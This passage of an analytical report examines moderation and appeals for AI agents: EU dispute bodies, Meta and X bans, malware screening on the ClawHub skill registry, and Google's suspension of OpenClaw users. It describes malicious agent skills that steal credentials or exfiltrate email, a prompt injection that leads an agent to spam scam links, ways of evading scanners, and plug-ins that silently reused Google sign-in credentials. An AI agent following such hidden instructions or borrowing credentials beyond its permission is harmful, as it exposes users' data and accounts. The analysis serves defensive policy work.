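Some of the evidence is missing for practical reasons rather than bad faith. One body reported that a complex sign-up process with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. These problems are fixable, but a platform that can't locate one post probably can't reconstruct an agent's session.

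### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Compliance depends mainly on the platform. User Rights measures how often the platform ends up treating the content as the ruling recommends, including cases where the ruling backed the platform or the platform conceded early. Eder and colleagues report that this rate is near 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

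The Appeals Centre has incomplete information about what happens after its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil-society groups had reported, and knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. It says platforms either rejected the rest or didn't respond.

Some disputes end before any ruling because User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. An early exchange like this would be useful for agents, because a deployer could send its own records while the platform's are still recent.

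### What the public database can show

The EU database of statements of reasons should let outsiders check enforcement at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the 630.27 million statements that eight large social networks submitted for the second half of 2025, and compared the database with the networks' own transparency reports, which followed a common EU template for the first time.

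All eight networks had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay between decision and submission was 17.6 days. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days and had a median delay of 30.9 days. YouTube usually took one day, and LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted almost immediately. Late entries prevent outsiders from spotting a wave of mistaken bans while it is happening, though they do not directly harm suspended users, who should receive a separate notice.

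The entries also give little information. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that platforms used generic categories and mostly referred to their terms of service without naming the exact provision. Those studies also found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but described the actions in their database entries as not fully automated. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, or the two must use different definitions of "fully automated".

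Two of the database's limitations would matter especially for agents. The earlier studies found that it had no proper way to represent some measures, including actions on accounts. Its entries also contain only metadata, and outsiders can't link them to a particular post or user. A similar database of agent suspensions could reveal a sudden rise in bans, but nobody could use it to check whether a particular ban was right.

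### Account bans at Meta and X in 2026

In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta accused Hanson of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and ruled out further internal review. Under the DSA, the Hansons could still have appealed to an outside body. Judging by Meta's record, they would most likely have received a default decision that Meta was free to ignore.

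In the same month, Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. More than 60,000 people have since signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Social Media Today reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU has fallen from about 7,700 to about 5,900. Meta could still comply with Article 20 with fewer staff, but not if software alone decided appeals. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta doesn't offer compliant ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

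Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times asked about. If the 13% figure is right, it's a good argument for letting AI make the initial decision, but a weaker one for letting AI decide the appeal, because similar software may repeat the original mistake.

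Outside the EU, users may have even less to rely on. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose accounts Meta shut down in September. Meta closed Ault's appeal within minutes and never said which rule the Facebook account had broken. Ault then paid US$14.99 for a subscription, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed the ticket. Meta hasn't explained the ban publicly, so it may have been justified, but Ault couldn't contest it without knowing what the accusation was.

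Ault suspects that someone tried to hack the account. Constantin also describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group and whose accounts were seized by hackers. Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material, and nothing Rodney tried worked until the New York Times intervened.

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, attributed the platform's mass suspension in March to a bug in a new spam filter, which falsely flagged accounts for roughly 12 hours. He said X had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026), which reports his explanation, does not say how many accounts were affected, so the remaining 1% could be a handful of people or thousands. Around the same time, users complained that X rejected appeals within seconds and sent notices that cited "aggressive and random repost and/or liking" without giving examples. If those complaints are accurate,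 individual appeals did little to correct the error, and users had to wait for X to find the bug.

Platforms should expect similar failures with agents. A filter that misclassifies one popular agent may suspend every copy of it at once, and reviewing thousands of separate appeals would be a slow way to discover the error. Once a platform finds a faulty filter, it should reinstate every agent the filter suspended, including those that did not appeal.

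In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but criticised Meta for making it indefinite. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* nevertheless describes a newer case as the Board's first review of account-level enforcement. Meta expects the review to make such decisions more transparent.

### Who could complain about an agent's suspension

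The DSA gives these rights to a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent is neither, so a person or company behind it has to make the complaint.

These appeal rights work well enough when the deployer has its own account. If a network suspends the account that a bakery's agent uses to answer customers, the bakery is the recipient of the service and can demand reasons and complain. Appeals are harder when an agent acts through a user's account. The user is clearly a recipient and can contest a ban, but may not know what the agent did. The deployer could find out, but may have no relationship with the platform.

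*Who does the DSA apply to?*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that anyone who engages with a service is a recipient, even without an account. A deployer could argue that it engages with the platform through its agent. The platform could answer that only the user does, with the agent as the user's tool. The text of the DSA doesn't settle this. Even if the deployer were a recipient, a platform without its contact details wouldn't owe it a statement of reasons.

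Users can ask someone else to exercise their DSA rights for them, but the law guarantees this only if the representative is a non-profit organisation. A commercial deployer that wanted to complain on behalf of all its users would have to rely on national rules about representation.

The law's focus on content is another obstacle. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a platform acts because information a recipient provided is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A spam post written by an agent fits that description, but it's less clear whether following 500 accounts or loading thousands of pages does. Article 20 does require a platform to reverse its decision if a complaint shows that the complainant's *conduct* doesn't warrant the measure, which suggests that behaviour is relevant. But a platform could still argue that a suspension purely for automated behaviour falls outside the procedure. Platforms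 have already made a similar argument about repeated sharing.

### What a reviewer would have to see

In cases about suspended accounts, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. That can be enough to decide a case about a person's account. In one case, TikTok sent a post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment, and the Appeals Centre agreed that the post broke the rule against inciting violence.

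The same method would often fail for an agent. Suppose a recruiter's agent sends 300 nearly identical messages in an hour on a professional network. Each message is polite, and the violation is in their number and timing, so a reviewer who saw only the last one would find nothing wrong.

Appeals are harder to judge when the agent was hijacked. If an agent reads a message containing a prompt injection and then sends a scam link to all the user's contacts, the reviewer would need the message, a timestamped log of the agent's actions, the user's original instruction and the version of the agent that was running. The platform usually holds the message and the log, while the deployer holds the instruction and the version details, so neither can give a full account alone. Both also have an interest in the outcome.

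Outside dispute bodies might not accept a case in which a prompt injection caused the agent's violation. The Appeals Centre doesn't handle disputes about hacked accounts. Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's dispute body rejected cases in which a suspension followed a hack, because it could not identify a distinct decision to challenge. A prompt injection isn't the same as a stolen password, but in both cases an outsider caused the violation. Deployers and users with the best excuse could therefore have no access to outside review.

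The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, and by then the deployer may have replaced the model. A ruling that the suspension was wrong would still clear the deployer's name, but it would be poor evidence that the current version is safe to readmit. The platform also has to keep activity records long enough for an appeal to be decided. A user can wait six months before complaining, and an outside body can take another 90 days, so many cases would be impossible to decide if the platform deleted its records after a month.

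## ClawHub: screening add-ons for AI agents

ClawHub is the public registry for sharing add-ons, called skills, for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It stores each version of a skill, so its reviewers can re-examine exactly what they judged, which the outside bodies that review account bans usually can't do. Accurate screening is difficult because malicious skills are rare and different scanners flag different skills. When so few skills are malicious, even a fairly good scanner will flag more honest publishers than dishonest ones. Automatic warnings can still be reasonable, but automatic removal needs much stronger evidence than a flag from one scanner.

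### What a skill can do

A skill is a folder that gives an agent a new ability. As Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, the folder contains a SKILL.md file, which holds a name, a description and written instructions, and sometimes it also contains scripts and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, it loads and follows the instructions. A skill for summarizing spreadsheets might tell the agent which columns to check and include a script that draws the charts.

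Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent will look for it. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. It gains no privileges of its own, but it directs how the agent uses that access. Unit 42, a security research group, adds that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is signed in to.

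*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculator skill that gave an outsider control of the user's computer and an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. Of the 632 vulnerabilities it records in malicious skills, 84% were in the SKILL.md files, so a scanner that inspects only code would miss most of them.

A registry also can't rely on what skill authors declare. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but Pandey and colleagues point out that in at least one major agent, this list only removes confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Of the 6,061 listings the researchers could check, only 770 declared anything, and 457 of those understated what their files could do.

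### The audits of early 2026

OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the registry's documentation from 2 February, describes a very open process in which a user published a skill and ClawHub stored it, gave it a version number and indexed it for search. By March, publishers had to sign in with a GitHub account, which anyone can open for free.

The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. Koi traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. More than 100 were disguised as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities, according to SC Media. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew.

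Other early counts differ. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42. *Technical Report* (2026), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk, reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand in an archive of ClawHub. The team didn't have time to review everything its detectors flagged.

Koi classed 12% of the registry's skills as malicious, but without the one campaign the count falls to six skills, or 0.2%. That is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two other registries, where a single actor was again behind more than half the cases. So the share of malicious skills may mostly reflect how many copies one attacker has uploaded lately. That is a good reason to suspend publishers as well as individual skills, although Snyk's researchers saw the same malicious skills reappear under new authors.

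### Screening, reports and appeals since then

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the several scanners that ClawHub now uses. Koc, Rivera and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they have an interest in the system they describe. Static analysis applies fixed rules to the code and text. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to judge whether a skill's instructions request too much authority or conceal something. ClawScan, another language-model reviewer, then gives a verdict based on these results and information about the skill's origin. In a snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026, it rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

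It is unclear whether all of these checks happen before users can install a skill. Koc and colleagues describe a gate before publication, but Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. The audit labels OpenClaw shows users run from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", with "Pending" for unfinished audits. The "Pending" label suggests that users can see at least some listings before the checks finish.

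ClawHub gives publishers much better reasons than Apple gave the developers it terminated. *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a skill for auditing OpenClaw's security as suspicious, with medium confidence, because the skill told the agent to download and run scripts from GitHub without declaring this. The notice also lists the version and date of the review, the model that made the judgment, and what users should inspect before installing the skill. An honest publisher could fix the problem using this notice alone.

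Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a skill for problems such as impersonation or misleading metadata. ClawHub can hide a listing, or place a publisher under a moderation hold that may also hide their later uploads. It can lift the hold if it confirms a false positive. When a scanner blocks a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload it under a new version number. That works well if the skill has a fault, but the publisher of a harmless skill has nothing to correct. In earlier documentation, OpenClaw told owners to request a rescan if they believed a decision was wrong.

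ClawHub also checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the registry. A publisher who crosses a threshold gets an automatic warning, and ClawHub may ban the account automatically if the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result. Lower-confidence signals can't trigger this. The warning is valuable, but the second scan is hardly an independent check, because a publisher the system misjudged the first time will probably fail again unless they change something or reach a person.

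Banned publishers can use an appeal form, but the rules set no deadline for an answer. According to OpenClaw's staff instructions, *clawhub moderation*, a ban hides all of a publisher's skills and revokes the keys their software uses to reach ClawHub. Lifting the ban restores the skills but not the keys. The instructions also require a reason for every moderation action, which should help whoever reviews it later.

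OpenClaw also publishes its scanning software, so that anyone can test a skill before uploading it. This should prevent a lot of honest mistakes. But attackers can use the software to adjust a malicious skill until it passes.

User reports will probably catch only a small part of what the scanners miss. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% of ClawHub's listings in June had no stars or comments. The registry had almost doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 listings to 65,175.

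### How often the scanners are right

ClawHub's scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners had flagged. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. Xiong and Zhang found that scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33.

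Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the scanners look for different things. Among the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. But ClawScan's verdicts are also automated, so they can't show which scanner was right. Determining that requires independent labels, and the studies that have them use quite different definitions.

Liu and colleagues probably have the most reliable labels. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and watched what it did. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills that had triggered an indicator and confirmed 157 as malicious, all of which the registries removed.

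The 157 confirmed candidates were fewer than 4% of the original candidates, but 157 is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked 413 of the candidates that had passed the test run and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which implies about 80 missed attacks among all the candidates that passed. Most of the 413 also contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never tested.

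In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which were concerning enough to need human review. The language-model scanner caught 61% of those skills, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Skills that need review aren't always malicious, so these figures don't show what share of malware ClawHub misses.

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best of those in use at a registry, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. A community tool called skill-vetter did better overall, missing 7.0% and wrongly flagging 6.3%. ClawHub's own static rules flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The results also depend on the language model behind the detector. Switching skill-vetter to GPT-5.4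 raised the share of benign skills it wrongly flagged from 6.3% to 31%.

The most common cause of false alarms was access to credentials or local files, which many useful skills need. One detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent its access key back to the service that issued it, which is how signing in normally works. A person would clear such a case quickly.

Holzbauer and colleagues had an automated reviewer compare the skill in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the rest of the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but the evidence is limited. Two people checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true malicious share of about 15%. An attacker could also build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

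Pandey and colleagues also found that their own scanner was inconsistent. It flagged 5.4% of 6,309 listings, but when they scanned 89 listings again, only 84% received the same verdict. A rescan is therefore a bad form of appeal, because it may clear a malicious skill by luck or repeat the same mistake against an honest publisher. They also note that about a third of the listings with any threat signal were openly offensive security tools. A better scanner won't settle whether a registry should carry these tools, which is a policy decision.

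### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 2% are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 of the 200 malicious skills and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 27% of those 670 alarms are correct, because harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 49 to 1.

The next table repeats the calculation with other shares of malicious skills, and with the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured.

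| Scanner, and share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example scanner, 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Example scanner, 12% (as in Koi's audit) | 1,080 | 440 | 71% | 120 |
| Example scanner, 0.16% (as in Liu and colleagues) | 14 | 499 | 3% | 2 |
| skill-scanner, 2% | 190 | 1,744 | 10% | 10 |
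| skill-vetter, 2% | 186 | 617 | 23% | 14 |
| ClawHub's static rules, 2% | 15 | 0 | 100% | 185 |

The same scanner's alarms can be mostly right during an attack like ClawHavoc and almost always wrong a few months later. A registry that starts removing skills automatically in an emergency should therefore reassess that policy afterwards. Even the perfect score in the last row is uncertain, because zero false alarms on 591 benign skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 50 false alarms for every 15 correct ones.

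The measured rates may not carry over to a live registry either. Some of the benign skills in the test were unusually hard cases, which would make the detectors look worse than they are. But Yang and colleagues report that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it had analysed. If 2% of those skills were malicious, it must have advised against installing at least 44% of the harmless ones.

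If the registry in the example removed every flagged skill, 490 honest publishers would lose a listing. If they all appealed, staff would have to review 490 cases, compared with 670 if they had checked every alarm before removing anything. Removing first therefore saves a lot of work only if many honest publishers don't appeal. It does protect users in the meantime, which is important when a skill might be stealing passwords. A reasonable compromise is to hide a newly flagged skill for a day or two until a person has looked at it.

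ClawHub could plausibly do this. It gained about 350 listings a day between March and June, which would produce about 23 alarms a day at the example's rates. Updates to existing skills would add to the load, but a small team could still handle it. At SkillSpector's actual rate, new listings alone would produce about 160 alarms a day.

Acting only when two scanners agree would reduce false alarms, but it would miss too many of the skills rated malicious. By the counts of Koc and colleagues, at most 34 of those 206 skills were flagged by more than one scanner. It would be better to follow the first alarm with a different kind of check, such as a test run or a look at the surrounding project. Holzbauer and colleagues put the cost of checking the project at about one cent per skill.

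ClawHub's graded labels make sense given these numbers, because most flagged skills stay available with a warning. But 38% of all skills get a "suspicious" verdict, so the verdict gives users very little information, and people who see that many warnings will probably stop reading them.

### Other registries and changes after approval

In January 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, no company that makes AI agents ran an official registry covering all skills in use. Users relied on community registries with quite different admission rules. Holzbauer and colleagues compare three of them as of March. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory both required publishers to sign in through GitHub, and SkillsDirectory also moderated submissions and checked them against more than 50 rules. Skills.sh had no sign-in for publishers and listed a skill after someone had installed it with the registry's command-line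 tool, if the tool's usage reporting was on.

The registries also differ in whether users get the files that the scanners checked. ClawHub distributes its own copy of each skill. The other two registries' command-line tools fetched the skill from GitHub during installation, so whoever controlled the GitHub project could change the skill after the scan. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned projects whose names an outsider could take over. The researchers reserved the names and told the registries.

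Hosting the files doesn't fully solve the problem, because many skills download other software when they run. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 listings declared that they depended on outside software, and 2,830 of them didn't fix the version of at least one dependency. Such a skill can become harmful when somebody else updates a library, even though the skill's publisher has done nothing and the registry's copy hasn't changed.

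Attackers already use later changes to make skills malicious, much as the developers of bait-and-switch apps did on Apple's store. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. A single scan can also miss malicious code in a skill that hasn't changed. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the fake skills was still listed on Skills.sh after passing three security scans.

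A registry should therefore scan every new version, distribute only the files it scanned, and require publishers to specify exact versions of any outside software their add-ons use. It should also rescan old listings as its scanners improve. The scanning need not cost much. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, one pass over the 65,175 listings ClawHub had in June would cost about $26 with the cheapest language-model set-up and $36,000 with the most expensive. The more expensive set-ups were not more accurate. Most of the cost would be paying people to review the alarms.

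## Google's suspension of OpenClaw users in early 2026

In February 2026 Google suspended people who had connected OpenClaw to its AI coding services, apparently without warning. By the end of the month it had promised to let everyone back, but some users were still suspended in May. Google had a good reason to act fast because, by its account, the extra traffic was degrading the service for other customers. But some suspended users didn't know the rule, and a few say they didn't know their software was breaking it. To regain access, they had to promise not to repeat the violation, which is hard to do reliably if they don't know what caused it.

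### How OpenClaw used Google's sign-in

Antigravity is Google's programming tool, in which AI agents write and run code. Gemini CLI offered similar help from the command line. Many customers paid a flat monthly fee for both, about $250 on the AI Ultra plan.

OpenClaw needs a language model to run. The approved way to connect it to Google's models is an API key, for which Google charges by the token (a small unit of text). PCWorld's *What’s behind the OpenClaw ban wave* (2026) describes a cheaper way that uses the OAuth credentials Google issues when a customer signs in to Antigravity. These credentials link later requests to the customer's plan, and a plug-in let OpenClaw send its own requests with them. According to OpenClaw's notes, a similar plug-in automatically extracted OAuth credentials from the user's installed copy of Gemini CLI. The user had signed in through Google's own page,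 as in proper delegated access, but had given permission only to Google's tool.

The price difference was large because OpenClaw uses so many tokens. PCWorld reports that asking it "how are you?" could take 30,000 tokens, compared with a couple of thousand for ChatGPT on the web, and that some users went through millions in an afternoon.

Google's terms for Antigravity forbid access through third-party software, give "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as an example, and allow Google to suspend or terminate the user's account. Google's Gemini CLI terms contain a similar clause.

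It is unclear when Google added these clauses. An earlier, undated copy of its Antigravity terms has no such clause, and a user in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, the main thread on Google's developer forum, says Google added the rule only after it had started banning people. The evidence for Gemini CLI conflicts. A commenter in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*, a thread on the programmers' site Hacker News, dated the change to about 26 February, but Shigeoka (2026), in *Gemini CLI Is Apache 2.0 Licensed, but Read the Terms of Service*, quotes the clause in a post dated 14 February. Perhaps the commenter saw a later edit, or Shigeoka updated the post. Neither date settles the users' complaint, because the first suspensions came at about the same time as Shigeoka's post.

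### The suspensions and Google's explanation

PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that error messages first appeared in large numbers around 12–14 February. Users who tried to connect were told that Google had disabled the service "for violation of Terms of Service" and were given an email address to contact if they thought this was a mistake. The message didn't identify the tool, date or clause involved, making it about as uninformative as the termination notices that Apple's developers complain about.

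Google explained the suspensions about ten days later. VentureBeat quotes Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, as saying that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service and that Google had needed a quick way to shut off that usage. Mohan also acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, so "malicious" seems the wrong word for them. He said they would get a way to regain access.

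Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, but some users said they had lost their whole Google account, including Gmail. PiunikaWeb describes a screenshot of an email telling one user that their Google account had been disabled, but the email cited only a policy violation and didn't mention OpenClaw. Others lost Gemini CLI as well as Antigravity but kept everything else. One possible explanation for the lost Google accounts, suggested on Hacker News, is that connecting Gmail to OpenClaw set off a separate security check. If so, Google may have described the Antigravity suspensions accurately even though some OpenClaw users also lost their email.

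Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the bans "pretty draconian". Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic at least got in touch about problems, whereas Google just banned people. According to PCWorld, however, Anthropic was banning users for the same practice, often without warning. When thousands of people may be using a tool, contacting its maker is an easy first step. OpenClaw (2026) eventually warned its own users on 26 February, adding a notice about the risk to their accounts and a confirmation step before they could connect through Gemini CLI.

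### The case for acting fast

Mohan argued that capacity was limited and that Google owed that capacity to the customers using the product as intended. The argument is strong because a flat fee only works if most people use much less than their allowance, and an agent that runs all day doesn't. A user in *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* supported the bans because one of Google's models had been overloaded for days, which hurt people who followed the rules. Antigravity also offers other companies' models. A Hacker News commenter who had worked on the proxy software said most people in those circles used it to reach Anthropic's Opus, which Google presumably has to pay for.

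Capacity and price seem enough to explain the suspensions. Google may also have had a commercial motive, since Steinberger had joined OpenAI a week before Mohan's statement, and VentureBeat points out that Google was cutting off a tool with ties to its main rival. But Google also suspended people for using other tools, and it kept selling API access to anyone who wanted to run OpenClaw.

The need for speed justifies stopping the traffic at once, but not keeping people out for weeks. Google could have slowed the accounts down, or suspended them for a day and emailed the owners an explanation. Either would have relieved its servers just as quickly. Several users asked why Google didn't just refuse the connection. That may have been difficult, because the requests carried credentials issued for Google's own tools, and Google may have recognised them only from an account's behaviour over time.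 But once it had identified them, it knew whose account it was and could have sent a warning.

The way Google chose accounts also doesn't fully fit its explanation. According to PiunikaWeb, Mohan said that Google blocked accounts whose activity came mostly from outside Antigravity, and that in many cases over 90% was proxy traffic. But an account can have a high share of outside activity without putting a heavy load on the service. Someone who never opens Antigravity and sends two test requests through another tool has a share of 100%. One forum user claims to have been suspended after doing almost that. A limit on the number of outside requests would have spared such users and still caught the heavy ones.

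### Appeals without a reviewer

Most of what is known about the appeals comes from posts on Google's forum by people who wanted their accounts back. Nobody has verified their stories, and the posters had an obvious reason to plead ignorance. The posts are good evidence of what the notices and staff replies said, because the same wording appears in many threads. They are also fair evidence of long delays. They can't show what share of the suspensions were wrongful, because people who got back in quickly had less reason to post and Google doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it suspended.

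Khoshbahar reports in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* having recently connected an Ultra plan to OpenClaw. Forum staff advised reporting the problem through the feedback tool inside Antigravity, but another user pointed out that someone locked out of Antigravity couldn't use it. Other users in the thread describe being passed between departments. Google Cloud support sent one to Google One, which handles personal subscriptions, and Google One sent them back. Another says Google One blamed a known bug and referred them to support for Android developers. Daniel_L, a subscriber suspended in early March, reports in *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals* (2026) that Google One's staff had no way to escalate these suspensions.

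One user in Khoshbahar's thread did get a real explanation after three weeks. Support said using the account's credentials in OpenClaw fell under a "zero tolerance policy" and that it couldn't reverse the suspension. This conflicts with Google's decision to readmit everyone, so support was either applying an older policy or hadn't heard about the new one.

Some users say they kept paying for a service they couldn't use. One says a support agent said the subscription wasn't refundable because it was legally for 30 terabytes of storage, with the AI as a free extra, but then refunded it as a courtesy.

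### The return of suspended users

PiunikaWeb reports that on 27 February Google announced it was reinstating everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the ban on those tools, named Claude Code and OpenCode alongside OpenClaw in its FAQ, and told people to use API keys instead. Google posted a longer announcement on GitHub as discussion 20632 in the Gemini CLI project, which RyanShook (2026) linked to on Hacker News the next day. According to commenters there, a suspended user fills in a form and gets access back automatically, but a second violation leads to a permanent ban. One commenter objected that the procedure included no appeal or review.

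A user in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* had to do little on the form beyond ticking "Yes, I understand" to acknowledge the policy on third-party tools. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* denies any breach of the rule and complains that the form had no space to say so.

Google's forum staff also began posting a standard message that a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" was under way, and they were still posting it around the end of March. In *Appeal for Account / API Access Suspension (Unintentional ToS Violation)*, Pei had apologised at length and promised to use only official API keys. In *Your access was restricted due to policy violations*, potter_harry1 had spent over a month asking which policy was involved. Both received the standard message, and potter_harry1 was still suspended a week later.

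The results were uneven. Some people in the main thread regained access after about two weeks. *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) reports that, in April, access had still not returned 90 hours after the form was submitted, though it had been expected within 24 to 72 hours. A user who replied to Daniel_L regained access on 2 May, after 24 days, and found out only by trying the service. Daniel_L had removed every outside tool and appealed several times, but was apparently still locked out then. Daniel_L didn't dispute the rule and only wanted to know whether the case was pending, overlooked or closed. A status page showing one of those three words would have answered the question and would take Google very little effort.

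### Users who didn't know the cause

Most of the users who posted admitted using a forbidden tool, but several said they hadn't realised what it was doing. Laker (2026), in *Antigravity/Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS)*, blamed an OpenClaw plug-in that had been silently taking Antigravity's credentials to make requests. Another user said OpenClaw fell back to the Antigravity sign-in while they were trying to prevent that. A third saw OpenClaw's "Sign in with Google" option and assumed Google permitted it. The mistake is understandable, since thousands of other sites use the same button legitimately.

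If the rule was in force, these suspensions aren't wrongful just because users didn't know they were breaking it, since their requests still used up capacity. But what happens next should depend on whether the user knew. Someone who evades API charges on purpose may need a penalty to stop, while someone who unknowingly used a plug-in that broke the rule mainly needs to know which plug-in it was.

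*Appeal* (2026), a forum post by an AI Pro subscriber, shows what can go wrong when a platform doesn't tell users why it suspended them. The subscriber had briefly used OpenClaw, assumed that was the reason for the suspension, ticked the box and regained access in three days. Google then suspended the account again. The subscriber now believes the real cause was an extension for monitoring usage limits, which had been sending automatic messages to trigger early resets. The subscriber had left it running because nobody had said it was a problem. The second suspension was still in place on 21 May.

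The subscriber may be wrong about the cause this time too. But if this account of events is accurate, they kept their promise about OpenClaw and still became a repeat offender. A notice listing the times of a few offending requests, and any name the software had sent with them, would probably have let the subscriber find the extension the first time.

### What a promise is worth

A ticked box is very weak evidence about an agent, because honest and dishonest users will both tick it, and neither has to show that anything has changed. Apple's improvement plans provide stronger evidence, because Apple checks that the changes were made.

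The box still puts the user on notice, so ignorance of the rule is no longer an excuse and a harsher penalty for a second violation is fairer. But that only works if the user understands the rule, and it was unclear in some cases. Google's documentation describes a mode for running Gemini CLI from scripts, with no person at the keyboard. A Hacker News commenter asked whether another program could use that mode, since the effect would be nearly the same as borrowing the credentials, and complained that Google's wording made it hard to tell. Users need a clear answer because the next penalty is a permanent ban.

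Google could also have checked whether users kept the promise. It evidently had traffic records, since it used them to choose whom to suspend. It could have restored access with a low limit for a week, watched for more outside requests, and then lifted the limit. Most cases would have needed no staff, and the check would have caught the forgotten extension while the penalty was still small.

### Reinstating everyone at once

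Bulk reinstatement was probably the right choice, because appeals were going unanswered for weeks and it also covered people who had never appealed. X had admitted a mistake when it reversed the suspensions caused by its faulty spam filter, but Google still maintained that these users had broken the rules. The restored accounts therefore can't simply be counted as overturned decisions, though counting them all as forgiven offenders would hide any wrongful suspensions.

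Google seems to have suspended some users by mistake. One subscriber in the main thread says they used only Google's official extension, on four work computers, one at a time. By their account, someone at Google checked the connection logs, found no violation and lifted the suspension, but the automated system then suspended them again for the same behaviour. Others report being suspended a second time after a few test requests or while using only the official Gemini CLI. The notice in the Gemini CLI case came from Google Cloud and cited "abusive activity", so that suspension may have had a different cause.

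A platform that restores accounts in bulk should therefore decide how the first suspension affects later penalties. A suspension that nobody has reviewed shouldn't count as a first offence towards a permanent ban. If a reviewer has cleared the user, the detection system needs to take that finding into account, or it may flag the same person again.

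## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to shut agents out

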